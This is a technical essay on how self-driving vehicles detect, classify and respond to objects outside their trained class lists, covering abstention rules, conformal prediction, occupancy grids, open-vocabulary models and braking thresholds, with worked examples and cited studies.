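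The table applies the rule to the four objects from the earlier softmax example, with $t = 0.2$, $w = 0.1$ and invented ratios.

| Object | $r$ | $g$ | Chow's rule | Combined score | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van | 0.16 | 0.1 | Name | 0.17 | Name |
| Scaffolding poles | 0.16 | 50 | Name | 5.16 | Abstain |
| Person pushing a bicycle | 0.51 | 0.2 | Abstain | 0.53 | Abstain |
| Site cabin | 0.003 | 5 | Name | 0.50 | Abstain |

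The system abstains on the outlines of the cyclist and the cabin for different reasons, and its output would be more useful to the planner if it included the reason. The planner can do much more with "pedestrian or cyclist" than with "unknown".

The difficulty is $g$, which depends on what unlisted objects look like. Franc and colleagues proved that no algorithm given only listed examples can learn to approximate the best rule for every possible mixture of objects, extending a similar result by Fang and colleagues on rejecting unknown classes. Franc and colleagues' own method, like the aerial-image method HOpenCls, also learns from unlabelled recordings. It trains a network to distinguish these recordings from the original training data, and treats whatever is more typical of the recordings as more likely to be unlisted. The method did better than existing ones in their tests, but on the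 road a change of season might obscure the small differences that rare unlisted objects make.

### Sets of labels with a guarantee

Conformal prediction lets a system express doubt without abstaining altogether. The system returns a set of labels instead of one, with a guarantee that the set contains the true label at least a chosen percentage of the time, such as 90%.

The common version holds back some labelled objects, for example 99. It scores each one as 1 minus the softmax probability of its true class, so a high score means the network did badly. It then takes the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. If that is 0.85, the set for a new object includes every class with a probability of at least 0.15. The van gets the set "vehicle", and the person pushing a bicycle gets "pedestrian or cyclist".

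The guarantee requires the new object and the held-back ones to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new object's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This requires no assumption about the network, though a bad network produces larger sets.

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* that there is a further, usually unstated assumption that the true label is among the candidates. A set built from the labels in the data can't contain a new label. They prove that the guaranteed coverage can fall by as much as the probability of a new label. In one of their examples, half of new objects have new labels, so the sets contain the true label at most 50% of the time instead of the promised 90%.

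On the road, the loss would be hard to notice in an average over all objects. If 1 object in 10,000 is unlisted, the guarantee that the set includes the correct class falls only from 90% to 89.99%, even though the set is wrong for every unlisted object.

Xie and colleagues add a "joker" to the prediction set, which stands for every label not yet seen. To decide when to include it, they start from a method that biologists use to estimate how many species they have missed. If 999 labelled objects include 29 that are each the only one of their type, the chance that the next object is of a new type is about (29 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 3%. Xie and colleagues' method also checks whether the new object resembles those one-off objects. It leaves the joker out only if there is enough evidence that the label is not new, and it reserves part of the permitted error rate for mistakes in this check. The basic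 version keeps the full guarantee for exchangeable data, while a refined version that produces smaller sets has only an approximate guarantee.

In tests on photographs of 2,000 celebrities, the refined version met its 80% target, while the standard method fell short when it had few labelled photographs, because many of the faces were new. But in simulated data where only around 0.6% of labels were new, the refined version always left the joker out and never covered a new label. It still met its target because new labels were so rare. If only one in 10,000 objects a car meets is unlisted, an average guarantee would permit the same behaviour. The estimate also needs annotators to record what each rare object is, but many driving datasets merge such objects into a void class.

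A listed class can also lack the examples needed to set its own threshold, as might happen with wheelchair users if training used all the labelled ones. In *Predicted Class Correction*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) estimate the threshold from the network's internal weights, which indicate how closely similar classes surround the class. For one type of audio equipment with no held-back examples, this raised the share of sets containing the right label from 66% to 75%. Across such classes in ImageNet, that share rose by about 6 percentage points for the worst-served class, but there was no gain on a large collection of plant and animal photographs. The method can't help with an unlisted object such as a mattress, because the network has no weights for a class it never learned.

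### Five hundred false alarms for each find

Suppose 1 tracked object in 10,000 is unlisted, and a detector flags 95% of unlisted objects but also wrongly flags 5% of listed ones. Out of a million objects, 100 are unlisted, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 999,900, which makes 49,995 false alarms, or about 526 for each unlisted object it correctly flags.

In general, if $\pi$ is the share of unlisted objects, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false-alarm rate, the probability that a flagged object is really unlisted is

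$$\frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per unlisted object found | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 526 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 105 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 11 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 49% |

The top row assumes better detection than current methods achieve. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, the best method in Pasarkar and Dieng's comparison detected only 24% of images from unknown classes similar to known ones, which would mean about 2,100 false alarms for each correct detection.

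The base rate also explains what the weight $w$ in the combined rule stands for. Let a wrong label on a listed object cost 1 and a listed label on an unlisted object cost $C$. Working through the expected costs as before gives

$$w = C\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

With 1 unlisted object in 10,000, a weight of 0.1 means that naming an unlisted object is treated as about 1,000 times as serious as confusing two listed ones. The site cabin's ratio of 5 then means it has only a 0.05% probability of being unlisted. At that probability it is almost certainly a vehicle, but the rule still withholds the label because it treats the rare mistake as so serious. If the mistake were treated as only 10 times as serious, the system would name the cabin and only just abstain on the poles.

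Such a weight is defensible if the planner responds to a flag by leaving a little more room. It would be disastrous if every flag made the car brake hard, because for every car that braked for a mattress, more than 500 would brake for ordinary traffic.

### Many frames of the same object

A car's sensors capture each object many times, and whether that helps depends on how the software combines the frames. Suppose the 5% false-alarm rate applies to each frame, the errors are independent, and an object appears in 20 frames. If one flagged frame is enough to call an object unknown, the software will mislabel 64% of listed objects as unknown. If it requires flags in at least half of the frames, it will mislabel only about one in 90 million, while still calling nearly every unlisted object unknown.

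Real errors are correlated across frames, since a van with an odd roof rack looks odd in every one. If 4% of listed objects trigger a flag in all 20 frames and the other false alarms are random, voting across frames removes only the random ones. At the same 95% recall, that still leaves about 420 false alarms for each unlisted object correctly flagged. A view from another angle or a different kind of sensor is more likely to help than another frame from the same camera a tenth of a second later.

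Repeated frames also make tests look stronger than they are. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee requires independent examples. Even a system that makes no errors in testing needs about 690 such examples to show with 99.9% confidence that its error rate is below 1%. Filming five parked cars for 14 seconds each at ten frames a second would produce 700 frames, but hardly more evidence than five examples. To show with the same confidence that a false-alarm rate is below 0.01%, a developer would need about 69,000 separate listed objects without one false alarm, though a robotaxi fleet could collect that many objects quickly.

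Duplicates distort Xie and colleagues' estimate too. A mattress that appears in 40 labelled frames does not count as a one-off, so the estimated chance of meeting something new falls. For this estimate, developers should count tracks instead of frames.

### Thresholds set without unknown objects

Recordings of listed objects are enough to set a threshold with a chosen false-alarm rate, but they don't show how many unlisted objects that threshold will catch. At the rate above, finding 100 unlisted objects for a test would take about a million tracked objects, and people would have to pick out the 100.

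Chen and colleagues set both the threshold and the balance between their two kinds of evidence using only known images. On aircraft, choosing the balance that labelled the most known images correctly would have let through 11% of the confident mistakes instead of 7%. They therefore shift the balance by a fixed step, and they justify the direction of the shift by how the unshifted balance had performed on unknown images. They concede that any substitute for real unknowns leaves a gap that nobody can check. Standard settings also transfer poorly between datasets. With its default threshold, ViM, one of the methods they compared, rejected 13% of known images on ImageNet and 84% on aircraft.

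In *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*, Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2025) estimate how likely a system's decision is to be wrong once it has named or rejected an object. If the system named the object, it may have accepted an unknown or confused two known classes. If it rejected the object, the only possible mistake is that the object was known. Their score, MPRisk, is a weighted sum of the probabilities of these mistakes.

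It also includes a penalty that is high when a picture is too poor to point to any particular person, known or unknown. An ordinary rejection score gets this case wrong. A badly blurred picture of a known face can land far from every known face, so the system rejects it with great confidence. A car's perception system could make the same mistake with a pedestrian in heavy rain, though Erlygin and colleagues tested faces, whales, voices and text rather than street scenes.

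Tuning the weights made the score much better at ranking wrong decisions ahead of right ones. On one set of faces, equal weights gave 0.44 and tuned weights 0.83, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. Tuning requires labelled mistakes, including mistakes on unknown people, and the best weights differed from one dataset to another. A developer who tuned them on crates and tyres could not be sure that they would work for loose animals.

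MPRisk also starts from a prior probability of 0.5 that an input is unknown. The "mixed" prior in the title refers to combining a fixed list of known classes with a continuous range of unknown ones, not to how common unknowns are. The choice of 0.5 may matter little for ranking decisions, and the researchers report that an earlier study found the underlying model robust to it. But a planner that reads the output as a probability could be badly misled, because a 90% chance of being unknown under an even prior becomes about 0.09% if only 1 object in 10,000 is unknown. An optional last step uses validation data to convert the score into an error probability, but the conversion holds only if unknowns are as common on the road as in that data.

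### A car that abstains is still moving

Much of the work on abstention treats the system's job as finished once it declines. Narasimhan and colleagues suggest forwarding hard cases to a human expert, and Geifman and El-Yaniv imagine a car that alerts its driver to take over. A doctor can look at a scan an hour later, but a car travelling at 45 mph covers 20 metres in the next second, whether or not its software has named the object ahead.

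A perception system that declines to name an object can still report its position, size and speed, so the planner can steer round it. The consequences of abstaining depend on what the planner does with an unnamed object. When Uber's software labelled Elaine Herzberg "other", for instance, it predicted that she would stay where she was.

This changes the threshold in Chow's rule. If the planner handles unnamed objects well and $d$ is only 0.05, the system should name an object only when the label is at least 95% likely to be correct. If the planner treats unnamed objects as permanently stationary, $d$ might be 0.6, and the system should use a label that is just over 40% likely to be correct. A developer who improves the handling of unnamed objects can therefore let the system abstain more often and tolerate more false alarms.

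The cost of declining also rises as the car gets closer to the object. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes a version of the classification problem in which the cost of abstaining varies with the input, and on the road it would have to vary with distance and speed. At 45 mph, a car travels 10 metres during a half-second wait for a clearer view. A car that needs 42 metres to stop, as Uber's did, can wait that long and still stop in time if the object is 80 metres away, but not if it is 45 metres away.

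## Can a vehicle perceive obstacles without a fixed class list?

A car can avoid a mattress without identifying it, as long as its software detects that something solid is blocking the lane. Class-agnostic detection finds occupied space without needing to name the object. Open-vocabulary models still name objects, but engineers can add new names without retraining the model. A few developers instead train one network to turn sensor data into steering, without an intermediate list of objects. The evidence for finding unlisted obstacles is strongest for class-agnostic detection, although an object's shape reveals little about what it will do next.

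### Filling a grid with evidence

An occupancy grid divides the space around the car into cells and stores the probability that each cell contains something. A lidar pulse that reflects off something in a cell is evidence that the cell is occupied, while a pulse that passes through the cell and reflects off something further away is evidence that it is empty. Cells behind the reflecting object stay unobserved.

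After each pulse, the software updates the odds that the cell is occupied:

$$\frac{P(\text{occupied} \mid z)}{P(\text{empty} \mid z)} = \frac{P(z \mid \text{occupied})}{P(z \mid \text{empty})} \times \frac{P(\text{occupied})}{P(\text{empty})}$$

Here $z$ is whether the pulse returned from the cell or passed through it. Suppose a pulse aimed at an occupied cell reflects there 60% of the time, because objects rarely fill a whole cell, and noise produces a false return from an empty cell 5% of the time. Each return then multiplies the odds that the cell is occupied by 0.60/0.05, or 12, and each pulse that passes through multiplies them by 0.40/0.95, or 0.42. The table shows these updates for one cell on an open road where 1% of cells are occupied.

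| Event | Odds | Probability that the cell is occupied |
|---|---|---|
| Before any pulse | 0.01 | 1% |
| First return | 0.12 | 11% |
| Second return | 1.45 | 59% |
| Third return | 17.5 | 95% |
| A pulse passes through | 7.3 | 88% |

After three returns, the software can be fairly confident that something is there, and no step of the calculation used a class.

The classical method assumes a static scene, as *Occ3D* (Tian, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) points out, so moving objects cause errors. If a pedestrian produces three returns from a cell and then walks on, four pulses must cross the empty cell before its probability of being occupied falls below 50%. With one pulse per scan and ten scans a second, cells stay marked as occupied for about half a metre behind her. The software is also slow to register an object that enters a long-empty cell. Once ten pulses have crossed the cell, the software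 needs six returns to consider it probably occupied, and a car at 45 mph covers 12 metres in that time. Developers can shorten this delay by limiting how far the odds of occupancy can fall, but then noise triggers more false alarms.

### Learned occupancy and its leftover class

Neural networks can predict a whole three-dimensional grid from camera images, including for moving scenes. Tian and colleagues built a benchmark for this task from the nuScenes and Waymo recordings. The network predicts whether each cell, or voxel, is free or occupied. It also gives each occupied voxel a class, with "general object" for anything outside the list. The table shows the scores of the researchers' own camera-only network as IoU, the overlap between predicted and true voxels, multiplied by 100.

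| Class | nuScenes | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| General objects | 8.1 | 6.3 |
| Pedestrians | 22.7 | 8.2 |
| Cars (nuScenes) or vehicles (Waymo) | 42.2 | 28.1 |
| Road surface | 53.3 | 68.0 |
| Average over all classes | 28.5 | 18.7 |

The scores for general objects are poor, but they don't show how often the network labelled an object as empty space. If it labels a rubbish bin "manmade", the bin's voxels count as errors even though a planner would still treat them as occupied. A fairer test of obstacle detection would merge all the classes that a car must not hit.

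The grid's range and resolution also matter. In these tests it extended 40 metres in each direction, slightly less than Uber's 2018 car needed to stop from 45 mph. Each voxel was 40 cm wide, and the network gives each voxel only one label, so a plank lying on the road could share a voxel and its label with the road surface.

Class lists also affect how researchers make the training data. A single lidar scan is too sparse to fill the grid, so Tian and colleagues overlaid scans from many moments. They first had to separate the moving objects, using boxes that annotators had drawn around objects in the listed classes. If a running animal has no box, as may happen, its overlaid scans form a blur. The network's training examples are therefore worst for moving objects outside the list.

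A network that has to classify what it detects also misclassifies objects, as other classifiers do. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) found in *ProOOD* that occupancy networks tend to assign unfamiliar objects to rare classes. For example, an earlier method labelled a piece of clothing "bicyclist". That method, from *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025), detected unknown objects with an AUROC of 0.655, where guessing gives 0.5.

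Sykora, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *TriO*, avoid the problem by dropping the classes. The researchers, most of them at Waabi, argue that a planner mainly needs to distinguish occupied space that blocks its path, such as a child sitting in the street, from occupied space that doesn't, such as a slope the car can drive up. Their network learns this from recordings that nobody has labelled by hand. Software produces the training labels in two steps:

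1. It marks the line from the lidar to each return as empty, and a short stretch just behind the return as occupied.
2. It fits flat patches to the ground and measures how far each return lies above its patch. Where this result is doubtful, it can use the camera image instead, because a small object may be visible there but hardly rise above the patch.

Human labels still play a small part, since the model that estimates depth from the images learned partly from annotated data.

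### Grouping the returns that no class claims

A planner also needs to know which occupied points belong together, because it can't measure the speed of a loose scatter of points. Wong, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Unknown Instances for Autonomous Driving*, worked on this problem at Uber about a year and a half after the Tempe crash. Their network gives every lidar return a position $\phi$ in a learned space, where returns from the same object lie close together whatever the object is. For each object it recognises, and for the road, the network also predicts a centre $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma^2$. The score of a return against each centre is

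$$-\frac{\lVert \phi - \mu \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{F}{2}\log \sigma^2$$

where $F$ is the number of dimensions. The return joins the object with the best score, unless every score is below a learned constant. A clustering algorithm then groups the leftover returns that are close together both in the real world and in the learned space. Each group becomes an unknown object.

The training recordings had labels only for vehicles, pedestrians, motorbikes and the road. In the test recordings, annotators outlined 10,127 objects of other kinds, and the network found 71% of them. It also found 67% of the 289 rare objects in a second collection, which included forklifts, tractors and horses. A simpler system that grouped unknown returns by location alone found about 54% of the objects in each set.

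These results leave out false alarms. Annotators had outlined only removable things, so Wong and colleagues did not penalise extra detections, which might have been real objects such as a flag fixed to a building. The network could therefore have reported many nonexistent objects without lowering its score. Grouping returns into objects was also hard in itself. Even when the researchers used the true labels to remove every return from a known class beforehand, the best version found only 80% of the unknown objects.

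Later methods choose the leftover returns differently. *Open-Set LiDAR Panoptic Segmentation Guided by Uncertainty-Aware Learning* (2025), for example, trains a network to output high uncertainty for unknown regions and uses that uncertainty to identify them.

### Explaining every sensor return

The driverless-truck company Aurora has a similar general rule, which it calls "No Measurement Left Behind". According to Aurora (2021), the software must account for every sensor measurement. It first assigns measurements to known types of object, fixed scenery, sensor artefacts, and things that obscure the view, such as exhaust. It then treats whatever remains as one or more generic objects. If a generic object moves, the software tracks it and predicts its path without identifying it.

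In one of Aurora's videos, a box falls out of a pickup truck. The software tags it as a generic object and sends its current and predicted positions to the planner, which stops the vehicle. Uber's software in Tempe, by contrast, assumed that unidentified objects would stay still.

Aurora's *Seeing with superhuman clarity* (2026) describes a component called the Remainder Explainer, which handles objects that don't fit the known classes. It computes a learned avoidance score for each object from its dimensions, motion and estimated material. Near El Paso, a truck came upon a charred trailer that was partly blocking its lane and was unlike anything in the training data. The component gave the trailer a high score, and the truck steered round it. The software also identifies a tumbleweed as soft, so the truck can run over it if traffic prevents a lane change.

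Aurora chose these examples and gives no error rates with them. It trains the Remainder Explainer for high recall, which usually means accepting more false alarms. The company warns that a vehicle might stop suddenly if its software mistook exhaust for an obstacle.

The design also replaces the list of object classes with a list of things to ignore, such as exhaust and artefacts, which the software has to recognise. If it mistakes a grey tarpaulin for fumes, it dismisses the measurement and misses the obstacle. Still, the new list is much shorter than a list of everything that might fall off a truck, and the software treats an object that matches nothing on it as an obstacle instead of as background.

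### What geometry leaves open

A cardboard box and a concrete block can have the same shape. Lidar and cameras pick up some clues to the material, such as brightness and texture, but software has to learn from examples what those clues mean. Aurora's estimate of the material therefore depends on its training data, even though its ability to detect the object may not.

An object's shape also does not show whether it is alive. A sitting dog and a sack of sand are both stationary, but the dog might run into the road.

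Once an object moves, the sensors can measure its motion directly, but only in part. Radar and Aurora's lidar use the Doppler effect, which reveals how fast something is moving towards or away from the sensor. TriO's network learns about motion from radar readings by comparing each one with

$$\mathbf{d} \cdot (\mathbf{f} - \mathbf{v})$$

where $\mathbf{f}$ is the object's predicted velocity, $\mathbf{v}$ is the sensor's velocity and $\mathbf{d}$ is the direction from the sensor to the object. For a pedestrian crossing directly ahead, $\mathbf{f}$ is at right angles to $\mathbf{d}$ and adds nothing to the result. A standing pedestrian would produce the same reading, so the software has to work out the crossing speed from successive positions.

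Thin objects can disappear from a grid. If a chain hangs across a cell and only one pulse in five hits it, the odds that the cell is occupied change by a factor of 12 × 0.42⁴, or about 0.38, over five pulses, so they keep falling as the scan continues. With the numbers used above, at least 26% of the pulses must hit the chain for the odds to rise. Waymo's cars have hit chains, although the public record doesn't show whether sparse returns were the reason.

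A denser or longer-range lidar helps a vehicle detect obstacles. Aurora's *Detecting and avoiding a ladder in the road* describes a truck that detected a ladder from more than 150 metres away. At 65 mph, a truck takes about five seconds to cover that distance.

TriO looks for anything that stands above the road, which leaves out hazards such as a missing manhole cover. A grid also can't show that a row of cones closes a lane, as in Waymo's freeway incidents.

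### Matching image regions to words

Language could supply some of the missing meaning. An open-vocabulary model such as CLIP learns from huge numbers of captioned pictures to turn images and text into vectors, so that the vectors for a picture and its caption point in similar directions. To classify part of a camera image, the software computes a vector for that part and compares it with the vector for each text prompt, such as "a photo of a car". It usually compares them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The prompt with the highest similarity becomes the label.

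In the invented example below, the image shows a mattress. The software multiplies the similarities by 100 and applies softmax, first with three prompts and then with four.

| Prompt | Similarity | Softmax, three prompts | Softmax, four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.001 |
| Pedestrian | 0.17 | 0.05 | Below 0.001 |
| Cyclist | 0.16 | 0.02 | Below 0.001 |
| Mattress | 0.27 | – | 0.999 |

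The model could already recognise a mattress, but it labelled one a car with 94% confidence until someone added "mattress" to its prompts. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, conclude that a finite set of prompts makes a vision-language model closed-set again, however much it learned in training. *LOC* (2025), a method for labelling voxels, expands the 16 nuScenes classes into 43, but the list is still fixed, and each voxel gets the label of the most similar prompt.

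Miller and colleagues measured the problem by testing every image twice, first with prompts for all the classes in the dataset and then without the prompts for the classes in that image. Every label the model gave in the second test was therefore wrong. They then checked whether a confidence threshold could separate these wrong labels from the correct ones in the first test.

A confidence threshold could not reliably separate correct labels from wrong ones for any of the six classifiers tested on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. With the threshold set to keep 95% of the correct labels, between 42% and 58% of accepted labels were wrong, depending on the model and the measure of confidence. Even the best model, LanguageBind, accepted about 26,600 of the 50,000 wrong labels. A threshold strict enough to make 95% of accepted labels correct kept at most 11% of the correct ones.

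The seven object detectors produced between 20 and 300 wrong boxes per image. These counts are inflated because they include boxes with very low confidence. But even with the confidence threshold set to keep 95% of the correct boxes, at least 78% of the accepted boxes were wrong.

Adding more words to the list can make the problem worse. The more related nouns Miller and colleagues added to the ImageNet prompts, the worse the classifiers got at both naming listed objects and rejecting unlisted ones, because each new word is another chance for a wrong match.

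In another test, an image counted as unknown if its best match was a meaningless string such as "braxl". With 2,500 such strings, the classifier ImageBind gave 22,872 wrong labels instead of 50,000, but its accuracy on listed objects fell from 76.8% to 68.4%. Adding 100 random vectors to the detector Detic removed every wrong box, but also nearly every correct one.

Naming an object in the prompt doesn't guarantee that an open-vocabulary model will detect it either. Sykora and colleagues compared their own geometric labels with open-vocabulary models on STU, the lidar benchmark of objects placed on roads. In one version of the test, they looked through each recording and added the names of the unusual objects to the prompts.

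| Method | Given the object's name? | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-vocabulary model | Yes | 59.5% |
| Height above the ground, lidar only | No | 62.8% |
| TriO's labels, camera only | No | 76.3% |
| TriO's labels, camera and lidar | No | 79.9% |

A simple measurement of height did slightly better than a model that had been given the answer. Training the TriO network on the labels narrowed the gap. Its recall was 71.3% with the geometric labels and 68.8% with labels from one of the open-vocabulary models, and its average precision was 81.6 and 72.3, respectively. These scores aren't comparable with those of the methods that flag unknown objects on STU, because TriO doesn't have to tell an unknown object from a car.

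Language may be better used to describe an obstacle that geometry has already found. *LegoOcc++* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) predicts occupancy from shape and attaches a language vector to the same piece of space. Engineers can then search the scene for any word. If an object matches none of the prompts, its name will be wrong or missing, but the space it fills still counts as occupied.

### Language features for lidar

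Language can also help flag an unknown object without naming it. In *ALOOD*, Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues (2026) leave an ordinary lidar detector unchanged and train a small additional network to convert its features for each object into a vector $\mathbf{v}$ that matches CLIP's vector for a sentence about the object. Some sentences give only the class ("This object is a pedestrian"), while others add the object's position, size and orientation.

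In use, the software compares $\mathbf{v}$ with stored text vectors $\mathbf{t}_i$ for the known classes and computes

$$s = \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert \, \max_i \cos(\mathbf{v}, \mathbf{t}_i)$$

A low score means the object is probably unknown. The length of $\mathbf{v}$ helps because the network was trained only on known objects and tends to respond differently to others.

The researchers treated the void classes of nuScenes, such as animals and debris, as unknown and trained only on scenes without them. They tested two versions of the detector, one that divides the lidar data into small boxes (voxels) and one that divides it into tall columns (pillars). The table shows the share of unknown objects that each method misclassified as known when it correctly accepted 95% of known objects.

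| Method | Voxel detector | Pillar detector |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 44.6% | 46.0% |
| Energy | 73.8% | 89.2% |
| Training on artificially resized objects | 37.0% | 66.7% |
| ALOOD | 37.3% | 38.8% |

ALOOD was the most consistent, but it still failed to flag more than a third of the unknown objects. It also works only on objects that the detector has boxed. Energy, which did better than softmax on some photo datasets, was by far the worst here.

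It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from language. ALOOD also feeds each box's size, position and orientation into the additional network. Without that information, ALOOD let through 46.4% of unknown objects on the voxel detector, slightly more than softmax did. Kösel and colleagues didn't test a version with the box measurements but no language, which might have done just as well.

### Hazards without a label

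The Challenge of Out-of-Label, or COOOL, tests whether software can pick out and name an unexpected hazard. AlShami, Kalita and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 dashcam videos of hazards, including kangaroos, wild boars, plastic bags and smoke, and released them only for testing. A system must decide when the driver began to react, which object is the hazard, and what to call it.

For the second task, the score is the number of correct choices divided by the number of true hazards or the number of guesses, whichever is larger. If the only hazard is a kangaroo and a program picks it along with three other objects, the program gets a quarter of a point. In most cases, three potential hazards are visible when the driver reacts, so if only one is real, a random choice would be right a third of the time. For the third task, the scorer checks only whether the class name appears in the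 system's description. A long caption is therefore more likely to include the right word, while "pig" might be marked wrong for a boar.

The baseline in *COOOL* is deliberately simple. It infers the driver's reaction from changes in how the boxes move, picks the object closest to the centre of the image, and uses a CLIP-based tool to write a caption. The paper doesn't report the baseline's score, so *COOOL* is useful mainly as a test design. A follow-up workshop, *2COOOL* (2025), continued the work. *Zero-shot Hazard Identification in Autonomous Driving* (2024), a case study on the benchmark, notes that the videos come from different parts of the world and vary in quality, which should make it hard to succeed by tuning a system to one camera.

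The benchmark covers judgements that an occupancy grid can't support, such as which of several visible animals is about to become a hazard. But the organisers supply boxes around the objects, so a system doesn't have to find them. More than 10,000 of the annotated hazards are smaller than 50 by 50 pixels, and finding those early enough may be harder than naming them. The first task also measures when a human reacted, not whether software could have reacted sooner. A correct explanation that arrives after the driver has braked would be more useful to engineers than to passengers.

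### Driving without labels

Networks that steer directly from sensor data, like those of Tesla, Wayve and Waabi, arguably remove the problem. In Tempe, a change of label erased the object's history, which can't happen if no component has to decide whether an object is a vehicle or "other". The network can also learn from drivers who steer round a mattress, without anyone labelling the mattress. And it can keep details that a label would leave out, such as a load slipping off a trailer.

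The opposing argument is that a network without a class list is still limited by the kinds of object in its training data, and nobody can read those kinds off as a list. Suppose that 1,000 kinds of object each appear on average once every 10 million miles, and that a network learns from 10 million miles of driving. About 370 of those kinds would be missing from its training data. A fleet would meet one of the 1,000 kinds about every 10,000 miles, and one of the missing kinds about every 27,000 miles. The network may still respond well to a missing kind that resembles something in its training data, but so may a detector with a class list.

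Recordings of human drivers are also ambiguous about why a driver acted. A driver who slows down near a mattress may be reacting to the mattress or to the brake lights of the car ahead. A network that learns to slow down only for brake lights will do well in traffic but hit the mattress on an empty road. If the software represented objects explicitly, engineers could at least check whether it had detected the mattress.

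Developers can add rare events through simulation. Aurora simulates sensor data for situations too dangerous or rare to record, including reconstructions of crashes from an NHTSA database. It also runs tests that include the planner to see how the truck responds. Someone still has to choose what to simulate, and a network may learn to recognise traces of the simulation instead of the object, as detectors did on early versions of *WayPOP*. But Ilyas and colleagues' tests with painted objects suggest that the choice of objects may matter less than their variety.

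Dropping explicit classes removes the errors that labels cause but not the shortage of examples, so the network can still depend on which kinds of objects appear in its training data. A network that only imitates drivers learns only about the obstacles those drivers met. One that also learns which parts of space are occupied, as TriO does, can use every sensor return from a surface as a training example, so it has less need to see each kind of object.

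However, classes can return at a later stage. When Sykora and colleagues adapted TriO to predict where objects would move, they used labelled boxes for a single class, vehicles. With about 100 labelled examples, it matched the strongest earlier methods trained on 10,000, so it had learned a great deal from the unlabelled recordings. But the result doesn't show how well it would predict the paths of other objects, such as a loose horse.

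A developer could test for a hidden class list by removing every recording that contains an animal, retraining the network, and checking on a test track whether the car still brakes for a moving dog dummy. TriO's test on STU comes close to this for perception, since the network had trained on a different dataset with different sensors. However, it measures only how well the network separates obstacles from the road, not whether a car would brake.

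## What should a vehicle do about an object it cannot identify?

A car can respond to an object without identifying it. It can stop, slow down, steer round the object or drive on, and the consequences of each choice depend on what the object is. Because the car must choose under this uncertainty, braking can be the right choice even if the object is almost certainly harmless.

### When braking pays

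Suppose an unidentified object in the car's path is either a person or an empty bag, and hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as braking needlessly. If the object is a person with probability $p$, the expected harm is $1{,}000p$ from driving on and about 1 from braking, so braking is better when $p$ is above 0.1%. At that probability, the car would brake for 999 bags for every person.

Braking costs more when another car is close behind, and it achieves less when the object is already too near. If $B$ is the cost of braking, $H$ the harm of hitting a person and $e$ the share of that harm that braking prevents, the car should brake when

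$$p > \frac{B}{eH}$$

The table uses invented values for how bad each outcome is. It assumes that hard braking in front of a close follower has a 5% chance of causing a rear-end crash, and that such a crash is 100 times as bad as a needless stop.

| Situation | Cost of braking | Harm prevented | Brake if the chance of a person exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking, nobody behind | 1 | All | 0.1% |
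| Hard braking, car close behind | 6 | All | 0.6% |
| Hard braking, car close behind, too late to stop | 6 | Half | 1.2% |
| Gentle slowing, started early | 0.05 | Half | 0.01% |

An object may also be dangerous to hit even if it is not a person. Suppose there is a 0.05% chance that it is a person and a 5% chance that it is a concrete block. If hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, and hitting the block is 100 times as bad, the expected harm of driving on is 0.5 + 5 = 5.5 times that of a needless stop. The car should brake, although the chance of a person alone would not justify it.

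The ratio of 1,000 is a value judgement, and a much higher ratio would make the car brake much more often. At a million to one, the threshold falls to 0.0001%, and a car in a busy city would hardly move.

A perception system can't reliably estimate probabilities as small as 0.1%. Softmax probabilities are calculated as if the object belonged to one of the listed classes, and a developer would need thousands of unusual objects to check whether such a small estimate was right. In practice, engineers have to make the judgement in advance by writing default rules for unidentified objects.

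### Slowing down to gain time

A car usually has some time before it must choose between an emergency stop and driving on. Suppose a car travelling at 45 mph detects an unidentified object 80 metres ahead. While the software collects more evidence, the car can keep its speed or brake gently at 2 m/s². The table shows how hard it would then have to brake to stop before the object.

| Time spent waiting | Braking needed after keeping speed | Braking needed after slowing gently |
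|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| 1 second | 3.4 m/s² | 2.7 m/s² |
| 2 seconds | 5.1 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² |
| 3 seconds | 10.3 m/s² | 3.5 m/s² |

After three seconds, the car that kept its speed can no longer stop in time, because it would have to brake harder than the limit of about 9 m/s² that police measured on the road in Tempe. The car that slowed down can still stop with moderate braking. If the object turns out to be a bag, that car speeds up again and has lost about a second. If the driver behind or a slippery road prevented a full stop, it would also hit the object less hard, since a car at 30 mph has less than half the kinetic energy it has at 45 mph.

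Slowing early works only if the software detects the object early. A car travelling at 65 mph on a freeway covers 87 metres in three seconds, so the object may come within detection range too late for the car to respond gently.

### What needless braking has cost

When a car brakes suddenly for no visible reason, drivers call it phantom braking. NHTSA investigated it in 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars for more than four years. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the agency and Tesla received reports on about 25,900 cars. In a typical case, a car using cruise control or Autopilot slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds on a fast road, often in sunshine with shadows on the surface. Investigators identified no collisions and closed the case in June 2026, citing "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers", though they did not rule out a defect.

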